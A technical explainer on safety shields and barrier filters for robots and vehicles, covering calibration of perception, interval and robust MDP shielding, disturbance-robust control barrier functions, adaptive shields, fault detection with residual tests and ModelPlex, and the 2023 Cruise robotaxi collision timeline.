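Calibrating perception for the worst viewpoint in each room gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the robot's route. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) used about 400 rooms with known obstacles to calibrate a network that draws boxes around obstacles. For each room, they calculated how much the boxes had to grow to enclose every obstacle from every viewpoint. In 100 new simulated rooms, the rate of missed obstacles stayed below the chosen limit, while a version calibrated on the average viewpoint exceeded its limit at every level tested. The guarantee requires stationary obstacles, a robot that knows its own position and new rooms that resemble the calibration rooms. In practice, Dixit and colleagues check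 a fixed sample of viewpoints, since checking all of them is impossible.

Coverage per image also doesn't ensure coverage over a whole run. At 95% coverage, a run of 20 images contains one wrong set on average. In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) therefore treat each run as a single sample and score it by its largest estimation error. With the chosen probability, the error in the next run stays within a threshold set from the calibration runs at every sampling time, and a separate bound covers the time between samples. Their filter can then guarantee that the actual state stays safe for a limited time. However, they assume that the calibration runs come from the same closed-loop process as later runs. This is hard to arrange, because the filter's margin depends on the calibration runs and affects how the machine moves.

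### Intervals on the error rates

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, measure the network's error rates separately for each true state, so the measurements remain valid when the policy changes. For example, if the network mislabels a quarter of the images taken near the edge, that rate stays the same however often the aircraft goes there.

The rates are estimated from a limited number of labelled images, so Scarbro and Mangal put a confidence interval around each one. If the network never outputs "right" for 100 images taken on the left, the 95% interval for that mistake still extends up to 3.6%. The engineer chooses a probability $\lambda$, and all the intervals together contain the true rates with at least that probability. A model with 16 states and 16 labels has 256 intervals, so for $\lambda = 0.95$ each interval is allowed only 1/256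 of the 5% chance of error, and the same 100 images give an upper limit of 8.8%.

The shield tracks every belief that is consistent with these intervals and the history. It uses an ordinary shield that lists the allowed actions for each true state. For a proposed action, it finds the lowest total probability that any of the tracked beliefs assigns to the states where the action is allowed. It permits the action if this probability is at least a threshold $\beta$.

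Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states, which can stand for the left and right sides of the taxiway. The starting probability of "left" is between 0.4 and 0.6. On the left, the data put the rate of "left" labels between 0.65 and 0.95 and the rate of "right" labels between 0.10 and 0.30. Since the two rates must add up to 1, the first is actually between 0.7 and 0.9. On the right, the rate of "left" labels is between 0.2 and 0.4 by the same reasoning. After a "left" label, the lowest and highest possible probabilities of being on the left are

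$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.538 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{27}{31} \approx 0.871.$$

The shield permits "steer right" only if $\beta$ is at most 7/13, so it permits the action at 0.5 and blocks it at 0.6. A shield that calculates a single belief from the middle of each range has a limit of 8/11, so it would permit the action even at 0.7.

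More observations can change the shield's decision. If the aircraft stays on the same side and the network outputs "left" again, the lower limit rises to 0.67. After six such labels in a row, it passes 0.95. This calculation assumes that the network's errors are independent. If glare on the camera causes the same mistake six times, the limit still passes 0.95 even though the label is wrong.

With more states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield stores only a lower and an upper limit for each state's probability. It updates each limit by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem whose formulas are all linear. The limits may include impossible beliefs, which can make the shield stricter but never more permissive. On the taxiing task, this approximation lowered the worst-case sum for an action by less than 0.05 on average.

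### The guarantee over 20 steps

Suppose that any action the ordinary shield allows keeps the plant in a designated safe set with a probability of at least $\gamma$. If the plant starts there and the planner uses only permitted actions, then

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\big[\,\Pr[\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}] \geq (\beta\gamma)^H\,\big] \geq \lambda.$$

The inner probability concerns the run, and the outer one concerns the labelled images. If the intervals are right, each permitted action has a probability of at least $\beta$ of being one that the ordinary shield would allow, and an action that shield would allow keeps the plant safe with a probability of at least $\gamma$.

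In the models that Scarbro and Mangal tested, $\gamma$ is 1. With $\beta = 0.95$, the shield guarantees only that a 20-step run stays safe with a probability of at least $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$. With $\beta = 0.9$, the figure is 12%. To guarantee 90%, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.995, and the shield would block many more actions. Actual safety was higher than the guarantee, with 66% of the taxiing runs avoiding failure at $\beta = 0.95$.

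The confidence $\lambda$ accounts only for random sampling error in the labelled images. If engineers took all the images in clear weather, the true error rates in fog may lie outside the intervals. The states are also coarse. The taxiing model divides position into five ranges and heading into three, and the network's accuracy may vary within a range. If it does, a policy that keeps the aircraft at the far end of one range could change the error rate for that state.

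### Four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four simulated tasks. In TaxiNet, an aircraft follows a centre line, with error rates based on real taxiing data. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a grid with 50 states but only three observations. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart. In Refuel, the agent moves through a grid with limited fuel and can't directly observe whether it is about to crash or run out of fuel.

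The planner was a reinforcement learning agent trained without a shield. When the shield blocked an action, it substituted a random permitted one, and if it permitted none, the run ended as stuck. For each run, Scarbro and Mangal drew the perception error rates from within the intervals. They tried nine thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, with 200 runs per condition. The table shows the results at each shield's lowest-failure threshold, with failures before the slash and stuck runs after it:

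| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 25.5% / 21.5% | 5.5% / 80.5% | Infeasible | Infeasible |
| Sample of possible beliefs | 26.5% / 26.5% | 8.5% / 86% | 0.5% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Single belief | 35.5% / 15.5% | 16% / 52.5% | 1.5% / 0% | 0% / 84% |
| Latest observation only | 8.5% / 91.5% | 1% / 99% | 1.5% / 0% | 0% / 97.5% |
| Support | 9% / 91% | 1% / 99% | 1.5% / 0% | Infeasible |

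In CartPole, the observation nearly identifies the state, so every shield that could run worked well. On TaxiNet, the support shield had no winning support, so its guarantee did not apply, and no run finished safely.

The interval shield failed less often than the single-belief shield on both TaxiNet and Obstacle, but the evidence for TaxiNet is weaker than it appears in the table. The interval shield's 25.5% failure rate was its best result across nine thresholds. At 0.95, the threshold used for the single-belief shield, it failed in 34% of runs, almost as many as the single-belief shield's 35.5%. The difference at that threshold was larger when Scarbro and Mangal searched the intervals for the most harmful error rates: the interval shield failed in 27% of runs and the single-belief shield in 37.5%. Another TaxiNet test with harmful error rates also varied the width of the intervals, and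 the best failure rates were 27% for the interval shield and 29.5% for the single-belief shield. In that test, the interval shield got stuck in 19.5% of runs and the single-belief shield in 0.5%.

### Fewer failures, more stuck runs

A run ends when it gets stuck, so it can't fail later. A shield that blocks more actions therefore tends to have fewer failures, even if it is no better at telling safe actions from dangerous ones. The shield that used only the latest observation had the lowest failure rate on TaxiNet, but none of its runs reached the end.

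With the stuck runs left out, 28% of the interval shield's runs on Obstacle failed, compared with 34% for the single belief. That gap is much smaller than the one between 5.5% and 16%. On TaxiNet, the figures were 32% and 42%. This comparison isn't entirely fair either, because the stuck runs may have been the most dangerous ones.

A simpler shield is better for completing as many runs as possible. With thresholds chosen for this purpose, the single-belief shield completed 63% of TaxiNet runs and 42% of Obstacle runs, while the interval shield completed 53% and 31%. On Refuel, the shield with no memory completed 97% of runs and failed in 3%, while the single-belief shield completed 62% and got stuck in most of the others. The stricter shields are preferable only where the machine can stop safely and a failure is much worse than an unfinished task.

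### Comparison with the conformal shield

Scarbro and Mangal tested the conformal shield separately, with the simulated camera data from the 2025 paper, so these results aren't comparable with the TaxiNet figures above:

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Conformal, 95% coverage | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Interval, $\beta = 0.9$ | 32% | 46% | 22% |
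| Single belief, $\beta = 0.95$ | 47% | 15% | 38% |

At 99.5% coverage, the conformal shield had the fewest failures, but 86% of the runs that didn't get stuck still failed. It prevented failures mainly by ending runs. One likely reason is that it uses only the latest image, while the belief-based shields can combine several uncertain images. The conformal shield might do worse in practice, because the test assumed its calibration data matched the conditions of use.

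The paper reports 200 runs for every row, but its uncertainty ranges for the interval and single-belief shields match 100 runs. The differences in the table are large enough that this hardly matters.

### Computing time

If engineers prepared a conformal shield for 15 states in advance, it would need an entry for each of the 32,767 possible sets of states. Scarbro and colleagues suggest computing entries only for the sets that occur.

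The interval shield solves a linear program for every limit at every update. On TaxiNet, this took 83.1 milliseconds per decision on average, compared with 21.2 milliseconds for a shield that samples possible beliefs and 9.4 microseconds for one that tracks a single belief. An average decision by the interval shield would barely fit into a 100-millisecond control cycle, and a much slower one would come too late. The sampled version can handle larger models, and took 384 milliseconds per decision on Refuel, which has 344 states. However, it lacks the formal guarantee because it may miss the most dangerous belief.

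## What guarantees survive when the model of the system's behaviour is wrong?

A shield can have the exact state and still mispredict the effect of a command. On the wet road, for example, the braking car's readings were right, but its brakes were weaker than modelled. Heck and colleagues describe a shield's decisions as safe "within the assumed model", and the car's braking fell outside that model.

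Engineers can treat model errors much as they treat state errors. They replace the single model with a set of models, and the shield permits only commands that are safe under all of them. The guarantee then holds if the true model is in the set.

### What 300 trials leave open

Suppose a robot drives over a tile beside a ledge 300 times without slipping. The estimated slip probability is 0 out of 300, so a shield that uses this estimate treats a slip as impossible. The Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the probabilities that are compatible with a count, gives an upper limit of

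$$1 - 0.025^{1/300} \approx 1.2\%$$

at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that crosses the tile 100 times has a 71% chance of slipping at least once.

As with the perception error rates, all the intervals in a model have to be right at once, so each has to be wider. These are the limits at 95% confidence for one transition and for 1,000 together:

| Trials without a slip | Upper limit for one transition | Upper limit with 1,000 transitions |
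|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.8% | 65.3% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 10.1% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| 20,000 | 0.02% | 0.05% |

### A shield for the worst model in the set

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield from these intervals. They use a robust MDP, which has a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible next-state distributions for each state and action where an ordinary MDP has one. The construction has four steps:

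1. A simulator tries every action in every state a fixed number of times and counts where it leads.
2. The software turns each count into a Clopper–Pearson interval. The set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains every distribution that fits the intervals.
3. An algorithm computes $\beta(s)$, an upper bound on the risk of a violation from $s$ if the planner acts as safely as possible and an adversary picks the worst distribution in the set at every step. It is 1 where a rule is already broken, and elsewhere it satisfies

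$$\beta(s) \geq \min_{a} \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\beta(s').$$

4. During operation, the shield tracks a risk budget $q$, as in the method for known probabilities. The planner declares a budget $q(s') \geq \beta(s')$ for each possible next state, and the shield permits the choice if

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,q(s') \leq q(s).$$

The delivery robot from the earlier example shows how much more restrictive this makes the shield. Each shortcut and the unavoidable last stretch had a 10% chance of a crash, and the total risk limit of 20% allowed one shortcut and one detour. Suppose engineers know only that 10 out of 100 trials ended in a crash on each shortcut and on the last stretch. The 95% interval for each crash probability runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. One shortcut plus the last stretch then has a worst-case risk of 32%, so the shield blocks both shortcuts.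 It would take about 12,000 trials with the same crash rate before the shield permitted one shortcut again.

This assumes that engineers know the detours can't end in a crash. If they know only that 100 trials on each detour went well, each detour may still carry a risk of 3.6%. Even the most careful route then has a worst-case risk of 23.5%, and no shield can meet the 20% limit.

### Which transitions are possible

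Trials alone can never prove that a transition doesn't exist. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore need to assume either that engineers know which transitions are possible and only the probabilities are unknown, or that they know a minimum probability $p_{\min}$ for every existing transition. In the second case, the method rules out further transitions once the lower limits on the probabilities of the observed ones add up to more than $1 - p_{\min}$. If every trial on the tile goes well and $p_{\min}$ is 1%, this takes 368 trials at 95% confidence for a single interval, so the 300 trials would not be enough.

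Minimum probabilities are hard to justify for a physical machine, because a failure could have a probability of one in a million. It is often easier to know which transitions are possible. For example, a map shows which cells a sliding robot could end up in.

### What the theorems say

Let $p$ be the accepted risk, $\psi$ the number of transitions and $\tau$ the permitted error probability of each interval. If $\beta$ is at most $p$ in the initial state, then

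$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\big[\,\Pr[\text{violation}] \leq p \text{ for every policy the shield permits}\,\big] \geq 1 - \psi\tau.$$

The theorem applies during training as well as to the finished policy, and it holds for any number of samples. The shield is stricter when there is little data, but no less safe.

A second theorem bounds the reward that this strictness costs. Suppose rewards are at most $Z$ per step in either direction and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\beta$ is the exact worst-case risk, the best shielded policy falls short of the best safe policy by at most

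$$\frac{2Z}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{T}\left(\gamma^{T} + \frac{T\eta + \Delta}{\kappa + T\eta + \Delta}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the largest difference between the true next-state distribution and any distribution in the learned set, and $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the worst-case risk and the true minimum risk. The slack $\kappa$ means that some policy keeps its risk at least $\kappa$ below the limit even in the worst case. The proof uses a policy that follows the best safe policy for $T$ steps and then switches to the one with slack $\kappa$.

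As the data grow, $\eta$ and $\Delta$ shrink to zero and the loss disappears. The theorem also requires positive slack and a shield whose simplified state doesn't merge histories that differ in reality. The bound is useful mainly for describing the limit. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a slack of 5%, bringing the bracket down to 2% requires an $\eta$ of around one in a million, far more accuracy than any of the experiments had.

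### Point estimates against intervals

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in simulated media streaming, a grid world with coloured bombs and a version of Pac-Man, each in two variants. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action and set the overall confidence to 95%. They compared four shields: one with the true probabilities, one with point estimates, one with intervals and known transitions, and one with intervals and a known $p_{\min}$.

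The shield with point estimates often earned a high reward but frequently missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. Both interval shields met that level whenever they could be built. They earned less reward with few samples, but with many samples their reward was close to that of the shield that had the true probabilities. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals from the smallest samples were so wide that no shield could satisfy the risk limit.

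The safety figures come from only 15 test episodes per training run and three runs per setting, which is enough to show the large shortfalls of the point estimates but not to distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk. The samples also came from the simulator later used to test the shield. On a real robot, intervals from a simulator would still describe the simulator's probabilities, and the theorem doesn't cover the difference between the simulator and the robot.

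Real machines often come with a log of past operation instead. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) computes a shield from such a fixed dataset. It also assumes known transitions, and it uses Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound that is much looser for rare events. For 300 trials without a slip, this bound gives an upper limit of 7.8% on the slip probability rather than 1.2%. The shield limits the worst-case risk from each state onwards but keeps no risk budget, so it doesn't bound the risk of a whole run. A log also has few entries for actions that the previous controller avoided, so the intervals for those actions are wide and the shield tends to block them even if they are harmless.

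### How far a disturbance can push the machine

For a machine in continuous motion, engineers usually describe model error as a disturbance, the difference between the motion the model predicts and the motion that occurs. For example, let $h$ be the distance from a moving robot hand to the box it is approaching, and let $v$ be the commanded rate of change of that distance. The hand doesn't follow commands perfectly, so the actual rate is $v + d$, where the disturbance $d$ is at most $\delta$ in size.

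An ordinary barrier filter requires $v \geq -\gamma h$, where $\gamma$ is again the barrier gain. At the surface of the box it commands the hand to stop, but the disturbance can still carry the hand inside until the filter's outward push balances it at $h = -\delta/\gamma$. With a disturbance of $\delta = 0.2$ metres per second and a gain of $\gamma = 10$ per second, that is 2 centimetres inside the box.

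A robust barrier filter adds the worst-case disturbance $\delta$ to the condition, which becomes $v \geq -\gamma h + \delta$, so the hand never touches the box. But the engineer has to know $\delta$ beforehand, and when there is no disturbance, the filter keeps the hand an unnecessary 2 centimetres from the box.

An input-to-state safe barrier function needs no value for $\delta$ while it runs. Its condition is

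$$\nabla h \cdot v \geq -\gamma h + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\|\nabla h\|^2,$$

where $v$ is now the vector of commanded velocities and $\varepsilon$ is a number the designer chooses. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the filter more cautious. The disturbance can reduce the rate of change of $h$ by at most $\|\nabla h\|\,\delta$, and completing the square shows that $\|\nabla h\|^2/\varepsilon - \|\nabla h\|\,\delta$ is never below $-\varepsilon\delta^2/4$. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore always satisfies

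$$h \geq -\frac{\varepsilon\,\delta^2}{4\gamma}.$$

The machine is guaranteed to stay within a slightly enlarged set, and the enlargement grows with the disturbance. For the robot hand with $\varepsilon = 10$, the hand can go at most 1 centimetre into the box. If the disturbance turns out to be twice as large, the limit is 4 centimetres, and the robust filter's original guarantee would no longer hold. An engineer who can estimate $\delta$ can draw the box a centimetre larger so that the hand does not touch the real box.

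### The humanoid test

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, put such a filter on the humanoid robot TOCABI. The controller's model gave the robot's mass as 96 kilograms, but a scale measured 102. The filter corrects the commanded joint velocities, and another controller turns them into motor torques 2,000 times a second. The filter's own equations do not include mass, so an error in the mass affects the filter only through the disturbance, because the joints follow their commands less accurately.

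In simulation, Lee and colleagues made the robot's parts 20% heavier than the controller's model assumed and commanded the hands to trace circles that passed through the torso. Without a filter, the left hand went more than 5 centimetres into the torso. An ordinary barrier filter and a filter that worked on accelerations and depended directly on the mass model each failed to prevent about half of the collisions at every gain they tried. The input-to-state safe filter with $\varepsilon = 10$ prevented all collisions for gains up to 30 per second.

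Collisions returned at gains of 35 and above, even though the formula implies that a higher gain should reduce the enlargement and make collisions less likely. The commands near the boundary began to jitter, which probably made them harder for the joints to follow. The size of the disturbance therefore depends partly on the filter, and a value of $\delta$ measured with one setting may be wrong for another.

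On the real robot, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset moved paper cups past a box and deliberately steered the right hand towards it. With $\varepsilon = 30$, the hand stayed out of the forbidden zone in all four attempts. With $\varepsilon = 50$, it entered the zone in all three, by up to 8 centimetres. The zone was a sphere larger than the box, so entering it didn't always mean hitting the box.

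Seven attempts are little evidence about how often the filter fails, but they show that the theorem alone doesn't make the robot safe. The theorem guarantees some bound for every $\varepsilon$, but at $\varepsilon = 50$ that bound was too large to be useful. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with small values of $\varepsilon$ and the gain and raising them until the robot performs well enough, so both are chosen by testing. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the 6 missing kilograms, because the robot estimated the box's position from visual markers and had other tracking errors.

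### Estimating the disturbance

A filter that always assumes the largest disturbance is needlessly cautious most of the time. A disturbance observer instead estimates the current disturbance from the machine's motion. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control Under Uncertainty* (Chen, Gao and Lin, 2023) treats the disturbance as an additional unknown state. The observer predicts the next measurement, compares it with the actual one and attributes any lasting difference to the disturbance. The barrier filter then compensates for the estimated disturbance and keeps a margin only for errors in the disturbance and state estimates.

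In the cruise-control example, an unknown force changes the car's acceleration by up to 1.96 metres per second squared over a ten-second cycle. If the disturbance changes by at most $\ell$ per second and the observer has bandwidth $\omega$, a measure of how fast it reacts, its estimate of the disturbance is off by at most about $2\ell/\omega$ once the initial error has died away. With the example's settings, this bound is 0.12 metres per second squared, a sixteenth of the maximum disturbance. A faster observer would reduce the error further but also amplify measurement noise.

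The bound assumes known limits on the size of the disturbance and its rate of change. When a car drives onto ice, the disturbance changes faster than the limit allows. After a sudden change, this observer's estimate would still fall short by 41% of the change at 0.1 seconds and 9% at 0.2 seconds.

Weak brakes are a harder case because wet and dry brakes produce the same motion while the car holds its speed, so the observer detects no disturbance. The difference appears only when the car brakes, and by then the car may be too close to an obstacle to stop. To predict how a machine will respond to a command in an emergency, a shield needs earlier data from that command or a milder version of it.

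### Shields that learn while they run

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a list of possible models, each with a proven safety rule. The shield permits an action only if it is safe under every model on the list, and it deletes a model as soon as an observation contradicts it. Suppose the list for the braking car contains a dry road, where the car can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, and a wet road, where it can brake at up to 3. At 20 metres per second, the shield initially requires 66.7 metres of stopping distance. If the car then brakes briefly at 4 metres per second squared, the shield rules out the wet road and the requirement at 20 metres per second falls to 40 metres.

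If the initial list of models includes an accurate one and some action is always safe under all remaining models, the machine is guaranteed to be safe from the first step, not just with some probability. Learning only makes the shield less strict. A variant of the algorithm favours actions that help distinguish the models. If every state offers a safe action of this kind for each wrong model, the algorithm eventually eliminates the wrong models. Otherwise, some may stay on the list forever, which reduces performance but not safety.

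Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simulated cruise control whose acceleration was off by an unknown factor that changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, their algorithm had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than their earlier method, which relied on a single model. In another test, a car had to pass an intersection and then a pedestrian. The algorithm restored the full list of models between the two, since a model that was wrong on one stretch of road may be right on the next.

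The proof also relies on accurate observations. One faulty reading could delete the correct model, and the shield would then go on working with the wrong ones. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, allow for noisy measurements. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a fixed point. If the driver commands the acceleration $u$, the train actually accelerates at $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. The shield works with a lower bound $\underline{\theta}$ and an upper bound $\bar{\varphi}$. If $B$ is the strongest braking command, the train at speed $v$ is certain to stop within

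$$\frac{v^2}{2(\underline{\theta} B - \bar{\varphi})}.$$

The designer proves once that the shield is safe for any true bounds, so the machine only has to update the bounds during operation. At 30 metres per second with $B = 1$, bounds of 0.6 and 0.1 give a stopping distance of 900 metres. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, the distance falls to 529 metres.

Each update from noisy data may produce a false bound, so the shield subtracts the probability of that error from a total safety budget $p$, for instance one in a million. When the budget runs out, the shield stops updating the bounds and the train continues with the existing ones. The theorem guarantees that the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-p$, even early in learning, provided the initial bounds are true.

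Averaging measurements makes the budget last longer. Suppose each acceleration measurement has a standard error of 0.1 metres per second squared, and each update is allowed a one in 100 million chance of failing. A single measurement then needs a margin of 0.56 metres per second squared, while an average of 100 measurements needs only 0.056.

The component that selects and weights the measurements must not have access to their values. If it could take 100 readings and keep the most favourable one, that reading would on average be about 2.5 standard errors too optimistic. For the same reason, the shield may not reuse a measurement in a later cycle. By then, earlier measurements have influenced where the train is.

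In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) recompute a discrete shield while the agent gathers data. They again assume that the possible transitions are known. In their example, an action's risk lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower one and permits it.

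The robust shield can block an action and so prevent the agent from ever collecting the data that would show the action is safe. The optimistic shield avoids this, but early in training it may permit actions whose true risk is above the limit. Even the robust shield does not track past risks, so the agent can still reach states where no action meets the limit. In those states, the shield permits the safest available action and any others that are nearly as safe.

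*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that starts with no model of the system. The algorithm builds an automaton from the agent's experience and merges situations that have led to similar results, so the shield can block some dangerous actions the agent has never tried. It treats any other untried action as safe, because blocking it would stop exploration. Safety is therefore guaranteed only once the automaton covers everything the system can do. The method also assumes that the system is deterministic once the actions of the agent and its environment are fixed.

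Across seven benchmarks, this shield averaged the fewest training episodes with unwanted behaviour. In a car-racing game, it reduced them by about 77% compared with no shield. In a grid shared with a randomly moving robot, it reduced them only from 6,996 to 5,623. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot would not survive thousands of collisions while its shield learned.

### Errors of structure

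All these sets and intervals describe uncertainty within a given model, so they don't help if the model lacks a relevant variable. Suppose a tile is wet a tenth of the time, and a robot slips on it in 10% of crossings when it is wet and never when it is dry, but the model has no variable for wetness. After 20,000 trials at random times with 200 slips, the 95% interval for the slip probability runs from 0.87% to 1.15%. This interval contains the average rate of 1%, but not the 10% rate when the tile is wet. Under the model, the chance of at least one slip in 20 crossings is 18%, but the actual chance is 88% if the tile is wet throughout. More data would only narrow the interval around the average.

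A quantity that the model treats as constant may also change. In the train example, the shield replaces a bound only when it finds a tighter one. If the train learns its bounds with cool brakes and the brakes then fade with heat to 0.6 metres per second squared, it needs 750 metres to stop. The shield still allows only 529, so the train can overshoot by 221 metres. Feng and colleagues require a "compatible" environment, and brakes that fade are not compatible with a constant $\theta$. Their language can describe quantities that vary, such as the slope of the track, but only if the designer anticipates the variation and can bound how fast it happens.

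Disturbance bounds tolerate more modelling errors, because any unmodelled force counts as a disturbance. A humanoid robot carrying an unexpected load may still stay within the bound. But the bound does not cover an obstacle missing from the model. If $h$ measures the distance to the box and a person reaches across the table, the filter has no condition that involves the person, and adding a margin to the robot's own motion does not create one.

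With Fulton and Platzer's method, a designer can add obstacle types to the list of models, such as one that moves in a straight line and one that moves in a circle. A pedestrian who stops and turns back fits neither. The shield may then delete every model because none matches the observations, and in the published algorithm an empty list permits every action. The water-tank shield also permitted every action after the pipe burst. The designer therefore has to add a rule that switches to a backup controller when the list is empty, and the safety of that controller must not depend on the deleted models.

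## How is a mismatch detected, and how does the system recover from it?

A margin protects the plant only while errors stay within their bounds. A system can detect larger errors by comparing sensor readings with its model's predictions. The right response depends on whether the plant is in danger, the estimated state is wrong, or the planner is working from an outdated record.

### Comparing predictions with measurements

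The residual, $r_t = y_t - \hat y_t$, is the difference between a measured value $y_t$ and its prediction $\hat y_t$. The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the braking car travels at 20 metres per second and gets a distance reading every tenth of a second. Its software predicts the gap from an earlier, trusted reading and the distance the wheels have covered since. The residual is the new reading minus the predicted gap, and noise makes it vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The dangerous error is a reading that is too long, so only positive residuals are tested. With a threshold of 1.5 metres, noise alone causes a false alarm about every 74 seconds.

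A cumulative-sum test adds up the residuals instead:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + r_t - b), \qquad \text{alarm if } S_t > \tau.$$

Subtracting the allowance $b$ in each step stops ordinary noise from building up. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't hide a later fault. Here is the test with $b = 0.5$ and $\tau = 2$ metres, for a sensor that starts to over-read by 1 metre at the fourth reading:

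| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual (m) | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Sum (m) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The alarm comes at the eighth reading, although no single residual reached 1.5 metres. For independent, normally distributed noise, the approximate averages are:

| Test | Time between false alarms | Readings needed to detect a 1-metre bias | Distance covered meanwhile |
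|---|---|---|---|
| Single residual above 1.5 m | 74 seconds | 6 | 13 m |
| Single residual above 1.9 m | 23 minutes | 28 | 56 m |
| Cumulative sum above 2 m | 26 minutes | 5 | 9 m |
| Cumulative sum above 3 m | 23 hours | 7 | 13 m |

Raising the cumulative threshold from 2 to 3 metres delays detection by about 4 metres of travel but makes false alarms about fifty times rarer. The delay is probably worth it if an alarm triggers full braking on a motorway. Even with the lower threshold, a bias of 20 centimetres goes undetected for about a minute on average, so the shield's margin still has to cover errors this small.

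The prediction must not depend on the sensor under test. If the software predicted each gap from that sensor's previous reading, a constant bias would show up only when it began, because every later prediction would contain the same error. A residual also doesn't identify its cause. If the car's wheels spin on ice, they turn farther than the car travels, and the residual becomes positive even though the distance sensor is right.

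### Checking each step against a proved model

A residual test detects improbable readings, while ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2014, detects steps that the model used in a safety proof doesn't allow. Engineers first prove that a controller keeps a model of the plant safe. ModelPlex then uses that model to derive a formula that compares two successive states and is true only if the model allows the step between them. As long as every observed step satisfies the formula, the real plant is behaving like the model, and the safety proof applies to it.

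For the water tank with the valve open, a one-second step from level $\ell$ to level $\ell^+$ fits the model if some permitted inflow $i$ and outflow $o$ explain it:

$$\exists\, i \in [1,2],\ o \in [0,1]:\quad \ell^+ = \ell + i - o.$$

The tank has no sensors for $i$ and $o$, so a computer can't check this directly. Eliminating both variables gives a condition on the levels alone, $0 \leq \ell^+ - \ell \leq 2$. With the valve closed, the condition is $-1 \leq \ell^+ - \ell \leq 0$. ModelPlex does such eliminations as formal proofs, so only simple arithmetic is left for run time.

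If a pipe bursts and the level drops by 5 litres in a second, the check fails and can trigger a backup controller. The shield by Alshiekh and colleagues would instead permit every action from then on. A slow leak of 0.3 litres per second passes the check as long as users draw no more than 0.7 litres per second. Missing the leak is harmless in this case because the proof covers any total outflow up to 1 litre per second. A cumulative-sum test could still find the leak if engineers knew the usual consumption.

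The check examines a step that has already happened, so it can come too late. If a pipe bursts, a tank that held 4 litres may be empty by the time the check runs. ModelPlex can therefore also derive a check that runs before a command takes effect and allows for a bounded deviation from the model until the next reading. Checks must also allow for noise. If each reading may be off by half a litre, the range of permitted changes must extend a litre further in both directions, and some real violations will then pass.

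### Bringing the plant back to safety

When a check fails, the system usually hands control to a backup controller, as in Simplex switching. A drone hovers, a robot arm stops and a car brakes. Stopping in a traffic lane creates new dangers, so a driverless car's software may instead look for a safer place to stop. The industry calls the resulting state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

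A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how such a manoeuvre can cause harm. Cruise (2024), a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, published an investigation that it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian on a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. Koopman combined the timelines from both parts of the investigation:

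| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering at 19.1 miles per hour |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 miles per hour, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
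| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

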